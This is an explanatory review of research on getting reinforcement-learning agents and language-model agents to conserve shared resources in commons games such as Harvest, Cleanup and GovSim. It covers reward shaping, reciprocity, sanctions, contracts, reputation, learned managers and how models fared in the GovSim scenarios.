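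Hughes and colleagues attribute the difference to what each game requires. A guilty agent in Cleanup can reduce its penalty by cleaning, because that produces apples for others. Fining a free-rider doesn't make cleaning more attractive to it. Harvest requires agents to hold back, and guilt is a noisy signal for this because it depends on how the apples happen to be arranged. A fine penalizes the overharvester at the right time and place.

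The timing of the envy and guilt terms appears to be essential. Stripping a patch brings an agent reward immediately but does its damage much later, so a learner has trouble connecting the two. The envy and guilt terms take effect as soon as one agent pulls ahead. When the researchers delayed these extra rewards, the benefit disappeared, which supports their view that inequity aversion works partly as an early warning.

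A designer rarely controls every agent in a commons, which limits the usefulness of guilt. Hughes and colleagues call their guilty agents "quite exploitable" and needed a whole group of them to get cooperation. Envy is less vulnerable to this problem, since one envious agent can police four selfish ones. But the researchers call this way of conserving apples grossly inefficient, because the group loses much of its reward to fines. Envy also works only where the environment already lets agents punish each other.

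### Mixed populations

Inequity aversion pulls every agent towards equal shares. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, let each agent have its own target. They took the idea from social psychology, where "social value orientation" describes how people prefer to divide rewards between themselves and others. They expressed it as an angle:

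θ = arctan(average reward of the others / own reward)

An agent's observed angle is 45° when it earns the same as the others' average, about 18° when it earns three times as much, and 90° when it earns nothing while others earn something. The agent's utility is its own reward minus w × |target angle − observed angle|, where w sets how strongly the target counts. McKee and colleagues call agents with a target of 0° individualistic, those at 45° prosocial and those at 90° altruistic. Taken literally, the formula reduces the 0° agents' utility whenever others earn anything, which makes them slightly worse than indifferent to others.

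The researchers trained populations of thirty agents and drew five at a time to play Cleanup or HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest with separate patches. In some populations all the agents had the same target, and in others the targets varied around a mean. The table shows the average group return, with equality in brackets, where 1 means all agents earned the same.

| Population | HarvestPatch | Cleanup |
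|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 (0.90) | −10 (0.16) |
| All 45° | 666 (0.97) | 1 (0.54) |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 (0.95) | 6 (0.38) |
| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 (0.76) | 1,939 (0.87) |
| All 90° | 1,553 (0.29) | 564 (0.41) |

Populations of uniform altruists had the highest return in HarvestPatch, but a few agents collected most of it. Even when every agent prefers that the others get the apples, some agents have to eat them, and these populations split into many providers and a few takers. Jaques and colleagues saw something similar when they trained agents on the group's total reward. In Cleanup, they found no solution scoring above 20 in which every agent earned more than zero.

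McKee and colleagues conclude that diversity helps. The median agent in their mixed HarvestPatch populations earned 27.8, against 15.8 in the uniform ones, and in Cleanup the figures were 14.4 and 4.2. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of diversity, because they trained no uniform population at 75°, where the mixed ones did best. At 45°, where they trained both kinds, mixing made little difference to the group return. The 75° populations may therefore have done well more because they were strongly but not wholly altruistic than because they were mixed. Some direct evidence for diversity comes from the HarvestPatch populations with high average targets, where the median return rose slightly as the targets became more varied.

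In one mixed HarvestPatch population, agents with higher targets more often left the last apple in a patch alone and kept farther from other agents. Spreading out reduces the number of agents on each patch without any agent having to drive others away with a beam.

### Influence and reciprocity

Inequity aversion and social value orientation both require agents to see one another's rewards. Jaques and colleagues dropped this requirement and rewarded agents for influencing what others did. At each step, an agent compares the probabilities of another agent's next moves, given the action it just took, with those probabilities averaged over all the actions it could have taken. Its extra reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions. Suppose the other agent can go left or right, and would go left with probability 0.9 after the action taken but 0.5 on average. The divergence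 is 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. If the action doesn't change the other agent's probabilities from their average, the extra reward is zero.

Influence became a way for agents to share information, which helped the group coordinate. In one Cleanup recording, an influencing agent moved only when it was going for an apple and otherwise stood still. Other agents could infer from its movements that there were apples beyond their view, and an agent cleaning the river could infer from its stillness that none had grown yet. The researchers saw a similar effect in Harvest.

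They tested three versions. The basic one scored 1,073 in Harvest and 190 in Cleanup. A version in which agents influenced each other through messages scored 951 and 166. A third version, in which each agent learned to predict the others' reactions instead of reading them from the others' networks, scored 588 and 392. Each version beat inequity aversion in one game and did worse in the other.

Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent may also influence others in uncooperative ways, so the motive to influence others encourages restraint less directly than guilt or altruism. They also discarded Harvest runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples. These runs scored very high because four harvesters deplete the trees less than five do.

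Reciprocity deals more directly with the selfish neighbour. In *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Eccles, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), one of five agents, the "innovator", learns only from its own reward. The other four, the "imitators", get an additional reward, −(N_imitator − N_innovator)², for treating others as well or as badly as the innovator does. N measures how considerate an agent's recent behaviour has been. In one version, N was hand-coded for Harvest as the number of apples left around each one an agent ate, up to three. In another, the imitators learned N by estimating how much each of the innovator's actions raised or lowered their own future reward.

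When an innovator grabs resources, four other agents soon do the same. Its own reward then falls within the same episode, so it can learn that restraint earns it more reward, even if it doesn't care about the other agents.

Selfish groups in this version of Harvest collected their apples early. On average, they ate an apple a tenth of the way through the episode, whereas a perfectly steady harvest would put the average at halfway. Groups with imitators also depleted the apples at first, then recovered and harvested more sustainably. They recovered faster and further when the researchers had defined considerate behaviour for them. With the learned measure, a typical group still came close to stripping the map.

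In Cleanup, Eccles and colleagues made several copies of an innovator that had learned to clean and let them continue learning without any imitators. Cleaning and group reward quickly fell. The innovator had remained selfish and had cleaned only because the imitators responded to its behavior. Reciprocity thus removes the need to change every agent's motives, but these experiments used four imitators with one innovator and do not show how few imitators would be enough.

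### Learning how the patch works

Selfish agents might conserve if they could predict the consequences of eating the last apple. Ríos, Quijano and Giraldo (2023) tested this in *Understanding the World to Solve Social Dilemmas using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* with DreamerV2, an algorithm in which an agent learns a model of how its surroundings will change and uses the model's predictions to work out its policy. They placed two such agents on a map with a single patch of apples and compared them with pairs trained by PPO and R2D2, which use no world model. Each pair trained for 2,000 episodes.

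The PPO and R2D2 agents kept exhausting the patch, but the agents with world models never fully depleted it. They learned to leave the last apple until others had grown back. Their motives were still selfish, so the result suggests that some depletion comes from failing to foresee the damage.

It is unclear how far this result extends to larger groups, because with two agents, each bears about half the damage it does, compared with a twelfth in the original commons game. The world-model agents also learned to attack each other with a time-out beam, so part of their success may have come from having the patch to themselves. All the methods trained for the same number of episodes, so DreamerV2 may simply have learned faster.

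### Shaping what others learn

Eccles's imitators changed what the innovator learned, although their reward included no term for its learning. Opponent-shaping algorithms explicitly account for how an agent's actions change what others learn.

LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018, does this by simulating the other agent's next learning step. An ordinary learner tries to increase V1(θ1, θ2), its expected reward given its own policy θ1 and the other agent's policy θ2. LOLA tries to increase V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2), where Δθ2 is the change the other agent is about to make to its policy. This simulation takes a lot of computation in large games. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, whose commons result appeared in the previous section, replaces it with a simple product.

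The method uses an agent's "advantage", the amount by which an action turns out better for it than it expected in that situation. An ordinary learner takes an action more often if its own advantage, A_own, is positive. Advantage Alignment uses

A* = A_own + w × δ × P × A_others

where P is the discounted sum of the agent's own past advantages, A_others is the sum of the other agents' current advantages, δ is the discount factor and w is a weight. Suppose that leaving an apple costs the agent 0.5 and brings the others 1 in total, with w = 1 and δ = 0.99. If things have gone well for the agent, with P = 2, then A* = −0.5 + 1.98 = 1.48, and it learns to leave such apples. If P = −2, then A* is −2.48, and it learns to eat them.

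The agent learns to benefit others when it has been doing well among them and to harm them when it hasn't. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it learned a strategy close to tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

The agent's own reward stays selfish, but the training calculation also uses the other agents' rewards. At a Nash equilibrium all the advantages are zero, so the extra term disappears. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* presents this as a virtue, because the method leaves stable outcomes undisturbed. It is also a theoretical limit, because the method does not push a group out of an equilibrium in which everyone overuses the resource.

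In Commons Harvest, the best policy combined restraint with force. The researchers tried three values of w and kept the best of ten training runs for each:

- At 0.5, agents ate apples as fast as they could.
- At 1, each agent guarded a bush, fired at agents that approached and ate with moderate restraint.
- At 2, agents moved between bushes and ate only some of the apples on each.

The policy at 2 gave the group the highest return when everyone followed it, but greedy agents exploited it. The score of 1.63 in the test with two greedy agents came from the bush guards. Much of the protection therefore came from territorial behaviour like that seen by Perolat and colleagues in 2017, but with more restraint inside the territory.

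The training also resembled the test. Five current copies of the agent trained with two agents from earlier in training, and five copies were later tested with two unfamiliar greedy agents. This was a sensible way to prepare them, but it makes the result weaker evidence about groups with a different mix of agents.

More recent work extends opponent shaping to language models. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning in social dilemmas converged on greedy play in every environment tested. The paper uses Advantage Alignment to look for strategies that cooperate and resist exploitation. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), one agent steered another towards mutually beneficial outcomes in a Stag Hunt and a modified prisoner's dilemma. The modification changed the shaping agent's payoffs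 so that it gained most from mutual cooperation, which again raises the question of who sets the motives. Neither game has a stock that can run out. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies the many-player version of Advantage Alignment to investment decisions.

### Playing with strangers

Most of these experiments test agents with the partners they trained with. Leibo and colleagues designed Melting Pot to test agents with unfamiliar partners. Their example is a maker of self-driving cars that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. The cars have to cope with other drivers in both cases.

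Researchers who use Melting Pot train a group of agents on a map, then test them on the same map with unfamiliar background agents. The trained agents are the majority in some tests and the minority in others. In another kind of test, every agent uses a copy of the same policy. This is a form of universalization, which means judging an action by asking what would happen if everyone did it. It exposes agents that do well only because others do a different job. The trained agents' policies stay fixed during testing, so they can respond to unfamiliar agents only in ways they have already learned.

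Across all the games, agents trained to share rewards did worse in these tests than selfish ones, although in some games the two had scored about equally during training. Leibo and colleagues explain that the reward-sharing agents had only learned to cooperate with cooperators, so defectors could exploit them. *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* found the same in a bargaining game, where reward-sharing agents did well with each other but kept cooperating when selfish agents took advantage of them.

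Selfishness did not always work, however. In Cleanup, only the reward-sharing agents learned to do significantly better than random movement. The background agents also usually earned more when they played with reward-sharing agents, even where sharing rewards did not benefit the reward-sharing agents themselves. Leibo and colleagues conclude that success will require agents to balance selfishness and concern for others according to the situation.

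*Melting Pot Contest*, by Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, reports that a public contest in 2023 drew more than 600 participants in over 100 teams, and that several entries beat the established baselines. The contest ranked entries by the submitted agents' average reward, which is a poor measure of how they treated others because an agent can raise that average by taking more from its neighbours. *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* therefore compares the submitted agents' rewards with those of the background agents and argues for additional measures. In *Beyond the high score*, Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) profile the entries' prosocial abilities and note that abstract behaviours such as following a convention are hard to control in both training and testing.

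## Can sanctions, contracts and outside managers make learning agents conserve?

The communities Ostrom studied relied on monitoring and penalties, and researchers have built similar institutions for learning agents. The removal beam in Perolat and colleagues' apple commons was a crude one, since it saved apples by removing harvesters from play. Later designs are less wasteful, but each depends on an assumption, such as a public record of who did what or a fine that no agent can avoid. Several also change the agents' rewards so that the agents are no longer purely selfish.

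### Taking turns by a shared clock

Shared resources are hard to conserve partly because users cannot tell how much the others are about to take. Danassis, Erden and Faltings (2021), in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal*, studied this problem in a simulated fishery based on economic models of commercial fishing. At each step an agent chooses an effort between 0 and 1, and the catch per unit of effort rises with the stock. Overfishing therefore lowers everyone's catch well before the fish run out. If x is the stock left after fishing and S is the level at which an unfished stock settles, the next stock is x × e^(1 − x/S). A stock much smaller than S grows about 2.7-fold in one step, and a stock at S stays the same.

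Each agent learns independently and observes its own last effort and catch, but not the size of the stock or the number of other boats. Danassis and colleagues' only change was to show all the agents the same number at each step. The number repeated in a fixed cycle, like the days of the week, and was unrelated to the fish.

Four agents shared a fishery so small that they would have emptied it in a single step if all had fished at full effort. In one run with a signal that cycled through four numbers, two agents learned to fish on the first and third numbers and the other two on the second and fourth. Without the signal, all four fished at every step with about 40% effort. In another run, with a cycle of three numbers, two agents took turns fishing on two of the numbers and both rested on the third, which let the stock recover.

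Across groups of up to 64 agents, the signal raised the total catch by 258% on average. A gain of 3,306% in one setting raises that average considerably, and the gain was below 10% where fish were plentiful. The range of scarcity in which the fishery survived widened by 46% on average. In groups of 32 and 64, agents without the signal exhausted every fishery that full effort could exhaust, while agents with the signal saved some of them. The signal also raised the catch when the cycle length differed from the group size. For 32 agents, a cycle of 16 raised the catch by 263% and a cycle of 48 by 474%, averaged over three levels of scarcity.

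Using a shared signal to take turns fishing is the simplest of the interventions because it needs no monitoring, fines or trust in a designer. Its results suggest that some depletion comes from a failure to coordinate cuts and not only from the temptation to cheat. But nothing stops an agent, such as a newcomer, from ignoring the rota. The intervention also depends on the learning method. Danassis and colleagues found no sustainable policies using an algorithm called DDPG, with or without the signal.

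### Learning what the group punishes

Punishment can deter an agent from ignoring a rota, provided the group agrees on what deserves punishment. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021) had agents learn what deserves punishment from each other's behaviour.

Each agent can hit others at short range with a beam. The first hit freezes the target for 25 steps. A second hit soon afterwards removes it for another 25 steps and takes away 10 points. Whenever an agent has another in range, firing counts as disapproval and holding fire counts as approval. Every agent receives a record of all such events in the group, including what the agent choosing whether to fire could see at the time.

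From this record, each agent trains a classifier, a neural network that looks at a scene and estimates the probability that a member of the group would fire. The agent's reward then gets an extra term:

- If it fires where the classifier puts that probability at 0.5 or more, it gains α.
- If it fires where the probability is lower, it loses β.
- If it does not fire, nothing changes.

In the main experiment, an agent gained 0.2 (α) for joining in punishment that the group already practised and lost 0.4 (β) for punishing on its own account, while eating a berry earned 1 or 2. Agents got no bonus for complying, and learned to comply because the others punished them when they didn't.

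The game was Allelopathic Harvest, in which sixteen agents eat red, green and blue berries and can replant any berry in another colour. Each colour grows faster the more of it there is, so a field of one colour produces three times as many berries as a field split equally among the three colours. Half the agents get double reward for red and half for green, and every agent has an incentive to eat rather than plant. An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and tends to turn grey when it eats, which makes free-riders easy to spot.

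Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier raised the leading colour's share of the field to more than half on average. They also ate enough extra berries to more than make up for the losses from being hit. The number of hits hardly changed, so the improvement came from the agents' choice of targets. Returns also rose in a version of Cleanup where the group had to settle on which of two kinds of pollution to clear.

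This evidence applies only indirectly to a commons, because the agents in Allelopathic Harvest fail mainly by planting too little rather than by eating too much. The norms they learn can also be bad, because the classifier amplifies whatever pattern of punishment happens to appear early in training. Some groups, for example, settled on blue berries, which no agent preferred.

The method relies heavily on the public record. In the Cleanup version, agents that learned only from punishments they had witnessed beat ordinary learners but did worse than agents with the full record. The record also counts every hit as disapproval, even though agents sometimes fire just to win a berry. The researchers also had to stop training the classifiers at a chosen point, because when training continued, returns rose early and then fell. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that once punishment has suppressed a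 behaviour, the classifier gets no more examples of it and may forget that the group disapproves.

Punishing takes time that an agent could spend eating. To get agents to punish anyway, the designer used α to reward every agent for doing so, which helps make up for the lost time.

### Reputation

Reputation can give agents a reason to cooperate even when nobody punishes them. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) compared 120 learning agents with 120 people, all playing Cleanup in groups of five. In one condition players could tell each other apart and see who had cleaned the river, and in the other they were largely anonymous. Among both agents and people, identifiable groups cleaned more, earned more and took turns at the river more often. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally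 complex public good provision game* (Hughes, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the same contrast.

The agents responded to reputation because their reward included it. They lost points for cleaning less than the group's average, and one-fifteenth as many for cleaning more by the same amount. *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that a reputation mechanism did not get learners to cooperate on its own, but did when combined with added rewards of this kind.

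*Gossip Agents* applied reputation to Harvest, with ten learning agents and a removal beam. An agent loses standing with a witness if it eats one of the last two apples in the witness's view, and gains standing if it stops beside such an apple and leaves it. Firing the beam at another agent lowers the shooter's standing only if the target is in good standing. When no apples remain in a witness's view, the witness lowers the standing of every agent it can see. At every step, an agent receives its current reputation, a number between −1 and 1, as extra reward, so a perfect reputation earns as much per step as eating one apple.

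With reputation, agents collected more than 110 apples each. Without it, they peaked near 67 early in training and then fell to about 50. The agents discovered their own ways of harvesting, but the designer had decided which acts were good and rewarded those acts, so it is not surprising that the agents learned to leave the last apples alone.

The results also depended on how widely agents shared their opinions of each other. When agents kept their opinions to themselves, sustainability varied widely between runs. When every opinion reached the whole group, the harvest was largest but less equal, possibly because everyone targeted agents with bad reputations. Sharing opinions only with neighbours kept most of the gain in sustainability without the loss of equality. In all these versions, an agent that punished an overharvester lost time for picking apples and got nothing in return. The experiment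 also assumed that gossip was truthful, although a selfish agent would have good reason to lie about its rivals.

### Contracts and payments

A fine that goes to the other users compensates them for the damage, and a contract can arrange this in advance. In *Get It in Writing*, Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022) let one agent propose a contract before play begins. The contract specifies which acts trigger a transfer of reward and how large the transfer is. The environment makes the transfers automatically if every agent accepts the contract; otherwise, the agents play the original game.

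Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. A lone defector gets 0 and its victim −3. Under the contract, a defector pays the other player 1.5, so a lone defector and its victim both end up with −1.5. If both defect, the payments cancel and each still gets −2. Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, since it yields −1 instead of −1.5 against a cooperator and −1.5 instead of −2 against a defector. Both players accept the contract because they will cooperate under it and get −1 each, while without it they would both defect and get −2.

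The five-user lake works the same way as long as the group repairs any damage. If the group fines a cheat more than the 0.6 tons gained by cheating and splits the fine among the other four users, each user's best catch is 10 tons whatever the others do.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved more generally that if agents can observe the whole state of the game and the range of possible contracts is wide enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group the highest total reward it can reach. In such an equilibrium, no agent could gain by changing its own policy in any situation, even one that never arises, which rules out empty threats.

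The highest total may not be shared fairly. In the prisoner's dilemma, the proposer could charge the other player a signing fee of 1. The other player would then end up with −2, no better than if it had refused, while the proposer would get 0. In the theorem's equilibria, the proposer keeps the whole gain in this way. Letting several agents propose contracts is not a simple fix, because the best total is then no longer guaranteed.

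Under the contract in Harvest, an agent that ate an apple with fewer than four others within a radius of five was fined between 0 and 10 points, which were divided equally among the other agents. The agents had no beam. They first practised under randomly chosen fines, then learned which fine to propose and whether to accept a proposed one. With four and eight agents, the total harvest was larger than under selfish learning and at least as large as that of a single controller trained to maximise it. With two agents, selfish learners did best, because the map was wide enough for them to stay out of each other's way.

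These agents chose only the size of the fine, because the researchers had already identified the harmful act and written it into the contract. Enforcing the contract would also require someone to count the apples around each one eaten. No agent could avoid a fine, since it directly changed the agent's reward. The result shows that selfish learners will accept and obey a good contract when enforcement is perfect and takes no resources.

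Voluntary payments need no enforcement, but they are weaker than contracts. Christoffersen and colleagues also tested gifts, which agents could make at any step, and found that they raised the harvest less than contracts did. Gifts cannot change a game's Nash equilibria, because nothing commits the giver to making them. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), agents learned what to pay others by working out how a payment would change what the recipient learned, and they reached a nearly optimal division of labour in Cleanup. This calculation requires the other agents' internal parameters, or a model of those agents built from their behaviour (*A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, 2023).

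Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, studied a simpler commitment in which each agent keeps a fixed share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. In the lake, a user who takes an extra ton gains 0.6 tons, while the others lose 1.6 in total. After sharing, the user's net gain is 0.6s − 1.6(1 − s)/4, which equals s − 0.4. Each user therefore does better by holding back if they all keep less than 40% of their catch. The scheme doesn't require identifying who overfished, but it does require all users to report their catch honestly and give most of it away.

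Willis and colleagues also showed when a commons needs such help. They trained selfish agents in Commons Harvest and added players one at a time. With two to four players, the agents kept the apples from running out in all five runs. With five to seven, they quickly ate all the apples.

### A manager outside the group

An outside manager can punish users so that they don't have to punish each other. In Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018), *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, a planning agent watches artificial learners play simple matrix games and gives them extra rewards and punishments based on its predictions of their next updates. The learners came to cooperate in games where they would otherwise probably have defected. In some games they kept cooperating after the researchers switched the planner off. Others required the planner indefinitely, though smaller rewards and punishments were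 enough as time went on.

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained a reinforcement-learning agent to manage a shared resource pool. Only people harvested from the pool, so the study shows how people respond to a learned manager, not how learning agents would.

Four players shared a pool of at most 200 units. In each round the manager allotted units to the players, who each decided how much to return and kept the rest as earnings. Returned units grew by 40% and went back into the pool. An empty pool could not recover. If the manager divides a full pool equally, each player gets 50 and must return about 36 to refill it. If one player keeps all 50 instead, that player earns about 36 more immediately, while the next equal share falls by only 12.5.

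The researchers compared the learned manager with three fixed rules. The first divided the pool equally, the second in proportion to what each player had last returned, and the third mixed the two. They trained the manager on neural networks that imitated earlier human players, rewarding it for the total these simulated players kept. They then tested every mechanism on 40 new groups of people for 40 rounds each.

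| Mechanism | What happened by round 40 |
|---|---|
| Equal | 5% of games still running, all with four active players |
| Mixed | 30% still running, all with four active players |
| Proportional | 60% still running, none with four active players |
| Learned manager | 65% still running, 55% of these with four active players |

The proportional rule permanently excluded any player who returned nothing, because that player got nothing in the next round and then had nothing to return. Often a single player was left to run the pool. Under the learned manager, players kept about 150% more in total than under the proportional rule, and divided it more equally.

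The manager also withheld allotments from players who returned nothing, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then brought them back with a generous offer. It was strict when the pool was low and shared more equally as the pool filled. Koster and colleagues turned this pattern into a simple rule that mixes equal and proportional divisions, with the equal division weighted by (pool/200)^22. That weight is about 10% at 180 units, about a third at 190, and 100% at 200. In a second experiment, players earned about as much under this rule as under the learned manager, with less inequality. A retrained manager later earned them more than the rule did, but again with more inequality.

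Players preferred the simple rule and judged it fairer and easier to understand. They may have preferred it partly because the researchers explained it clearly, but told players with the learned manager only that it aimed to maximise everyone's earnings.

The manager saw what each player returned and could exclude anyone without the other players losing anything. Koster and colleagues note that their game differs from the classic problem, in which users draw freely from the pool. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the approach to networks, where each user is also a local pool and users exchange with their neighbours. In both designs, the manager decides what users receive. A real fishery would have to stop boats from taking fish without permission before such a manager could work.

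## What happened when language models shared a fishery, a pasture and a river?

A language model can read that a stock regrows, how fast, and what everybody else took last month, whereas the learning agents in Commons Harvest had to find out by trial and error that apples grow back. GovSim, short for Governance of the Commons Simulation, gives this information to groups of language models that share a resource for up to twelve months. Piatti and colleagues presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in December 2024. Most of the models they tested used up the whole resource in the first month. Newer models have since replaced all of them, so the results describe the systems of early 2024, but many later experiments build on the same design.

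### How a language model becomes a fisher

A language model turns one text into another, with no goal of its own and no memory of earlier months. GovSim therefore includes a goal and a record of earlier months in the prompt it sends the model whenever an agent has to act. The prompt opens with the rules. The model plays John, who fishes in a lake with Kate, Jack, Emma and Luke. The lake follows the rules of the five-user lake in the first section, and each fisher may request 0 to 100 tons a month. Each ton earns $1,000. The prompt includes one worked example, in which the five take 30 tons out of 90 and the lake returns to 100.

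The thousand dollars are only words in the prompt and don't update the model the way a reward updates a reinforcement-learning agent. Any selfishness the agents show comes from the goal in the prompt and from habits the model acquired in its original training.

Each fisher's goal is to "optimize his income in the long run over many months", which requires patience. The rules give no end date, so the agents can't reason backwards from a final month. A fisher who takes the long run seriously is patient enough to be above the cut-off of five sixths at which restraint can be stable in this lake. The agents could therefore have conserved the fish and still been as self-interested as instructed.

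The date, the place and the agent's memories follow the rules in the prompt. The memories are a list of dated sentences that record, for example, how much fish was in the lake, how much the agent wanted to catch and how much it caught. The memory system is adapted from Generative Agents, an earlier simulation of characters going about their daily lives. After each conversation the model writes down what its character should remember, and it draws general conclusions from the stored notes. If the group agrees on a limit of 10 tons each, the agreement carries over to the next month only through these notes. The prompt ends with the question of how many tons the agent would catch and an instruction to think step by step before giving a number.

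### A month at the lake

Each month begins with the harvest. The five agents privately choose how much to catch, all at the same time, so none can respond to another's catch until the following month. If they ask for more than the lake holds, the software hands out the fish one ton at a time to randomly chosen agents whose requests are not yet filled. If all five ask for 100 tons when the lake holds 100, each gets about 20.

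At the end of the month, the agents meet in a group chat set in a restaurant. A scripted "mayor" reads out each agent's catch. The agents then discuss whatever they like, and each speaker can name the next one or end the conversation. They can complain, propose quotas and make promises, but the software doesn't enforce the quotas or promises.

In one recorded conversation, after the group had taken 49 tons from a full lake, John said they were cutting it close, and Kate suggested a joint limit of 40 tons a month. Such a limit leaves a margin for mistakes, but the group gives up 10 tons a month that it could have caught safely.

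After the discussion, the remaining fish double and the next month begins. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it collapses and the run ends.

The agents make their first catch before they have talked to each other, so it depends entirely on how each agent interprets the written rules. If they empty the lake in January, they never get to act on anything they agree on in the restaurant.

### The same numbers in three settings

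Piatti and colleagues wrote two more scenarios that use the same arithmetic as the lake. In the pasture, five shepherds decide how many flocks of sheep, from 0 to 100, to graze on 100 hectares of shared grass. Each flock eats one hectare a month and saves its owner $1,000 in feed. The remaining grass then doubles, up to 100 hectares. In the river, five factory owners decide how many pallets of widgets to make. Each pallet pollutes 1% of the river, and the clean share doubles at the end of the month, up to 100%.

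The collapse level is 5 units in all three scenarios. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025), which reran part of the experiment, describes them as mathematically equivalent, with only the context changed. The best strategy is therefore the same in each, and if a model behaves differently in two of them, the payoffs cannot be the reason.

### Scoring a run

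Let f(t) be the sustainability threshold in month t, which is 50 units when the stock is full. Let R_i be agent i's total harvest over the run. The main measures are:

- Survival time, m: the number of months that begin with the stock above the collapse level, up to 12.
- Survival rate: the share of runs with m = 12.
- Efficiency: 1 − max(0, 12 × 50 − ΣR_i) / (12 × 50), which is the group's harvest as a share of 600, capped at 100%.
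- Equality: 1 − ΣΣ|R_i − R_j| / (2 × 5 × ΣR_i), which is 1 minus the Gini coefficient, as in Perolat and colleagues' apple game.
- Over-usage: the number of individual catches larger than f(t), divided by 5 × m.

The efficiency formula needs its cap because a group can take slightly more than 600 tons. Five fishers who together took 50 tons a month through November and then emptied the lake in December would catch 650.

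A group that empties the lake in the first month catches 100 tons out of a possible 600, an efficiency of 16.7%, which is what the weakest models scored. Piatti and colleagues report the same outcome as a gain of 20 tons per agent out of 120. Efficiency needs to be read together with survival, because a group of five that caught only 10 tons a month in total would last the year with an efficiency of 20%, barely better than the group that emptied the lake. A group can also survive on a badly depleted stock, since a lake of 10 tons supports a catch of one ton per member each month indefinitely.

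High equality scores mean little when the stock is gone after a month. If five agents all ask for far more than they can get, dividing 100 tons among them at random gives an equality score of about 90% on average. GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, emptied the pasture and the river in the first month of every run and scored 91% in both. Llama-2-70B, an open model from Meta, scored 100% in the fishery because its five agents emptied the lake by catching exactly 20 tons each.

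Over-usage is the least reliable of these measures because, as defined, it compares one agent's catch with the threshold for the whole group. If five agents each take 20 tons from a full lake, they empty it, but none of their catches counts as over-usage because each is below the 50-ton threshold. It would be better to compare each catch with the agent's equal share of the threshold, a tenth of the stock, as the first version of the paper did.

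The published figures fit neither reading. A one-month run has five catches, so it can only score 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. Yet Anthropic's Claude-3 Haiku scored 35.71% in all five of its one-month runs in the fishery. That is five fourteenths, which suggests that the software divided by something other than the number of catches. The figures may still be useful for rough comparisons between groups, but they do not measure the share of catches that were too large.

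### Which models kept the resource alive

Piatti and colleagues count fifteen models, but their detailed results list sixteen because the original GPT-4 appears separately from its successor, GPT-4-turbo. Each group consisted of five copies of one model, and each model played every scenario five times with different random seeds. The researchers set the temperature to zero, so each model always chose the most probable next word. The table shows how many runs lasted all twelve months in the basic version, where the agents got no hints and faced no greedy newcomer.

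| Model | Fishery | Pasture | River | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 53.3% |
| Claude-3 Opus | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 46.7% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 40.0% |
| Qwen-110B | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 20.0% |
| GPT-4 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 6.7% |
| Eleven others | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

Altogether 25 of 240 runs survived. Qwen-110B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, was the only model with openly available weights to have any survivors.

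The eleven models with no surviving runs mostly failed by a wide margin. More than 150 of their 165 runs ended in the first month, and seven of the models never reached a second month in any scenario. To collapse a full lake that quickly, a group has to take more than 95 tons, nearly twice the threshold. A group that exceeded the threshold by only a ton or two could fish for months before the lake collapsed. These groups had also read a worked example in which five fishers took a third of the stock and the lake recovered completely.

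Even the better models sometimes preserved a resource but harvested much less than they could have. GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o both kept the fishery going in every run, but GPT-4-turbo reached an efficiency of 91% and GPT-4o only 59%. GPT-4o's agents each caught about 6 tons a month on average when they could have caught 10. Across all three scenarios, GPT-4o had the highest survival rate and the highest efficiency, but that efficiency averaged only 55%. It lost some of the potential harvest to collapses in the pasture and the river, and some to overly cautious fishing.

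### Why the fishery was easiest

Sixteen of the 25 surviving runs were in the fishery, five in the pasture and four at the river. The contrast was clearest with GPT-4-turbo, which preserved the fish in all five fishery runs but ran out of grass in the second month of every pasture run, although both scenarios used the same numbers.

A likely reason is that the catch and the stock in the fishery are both measured in tons of fish. In the pasture, the agent chooses a number of flocks but the stock is grass, and at the river it chooses pallets of widgets but the stock is the percentage of water that is still clean. The conversion is always one to one, but the model has to notice that it needs to convert before it can see the danger. Familiarity may also help, since overfishing is the standard example of a depleted commons and models have probably read a good deal about it. A story about factory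 owners may instead make them think of production targets.

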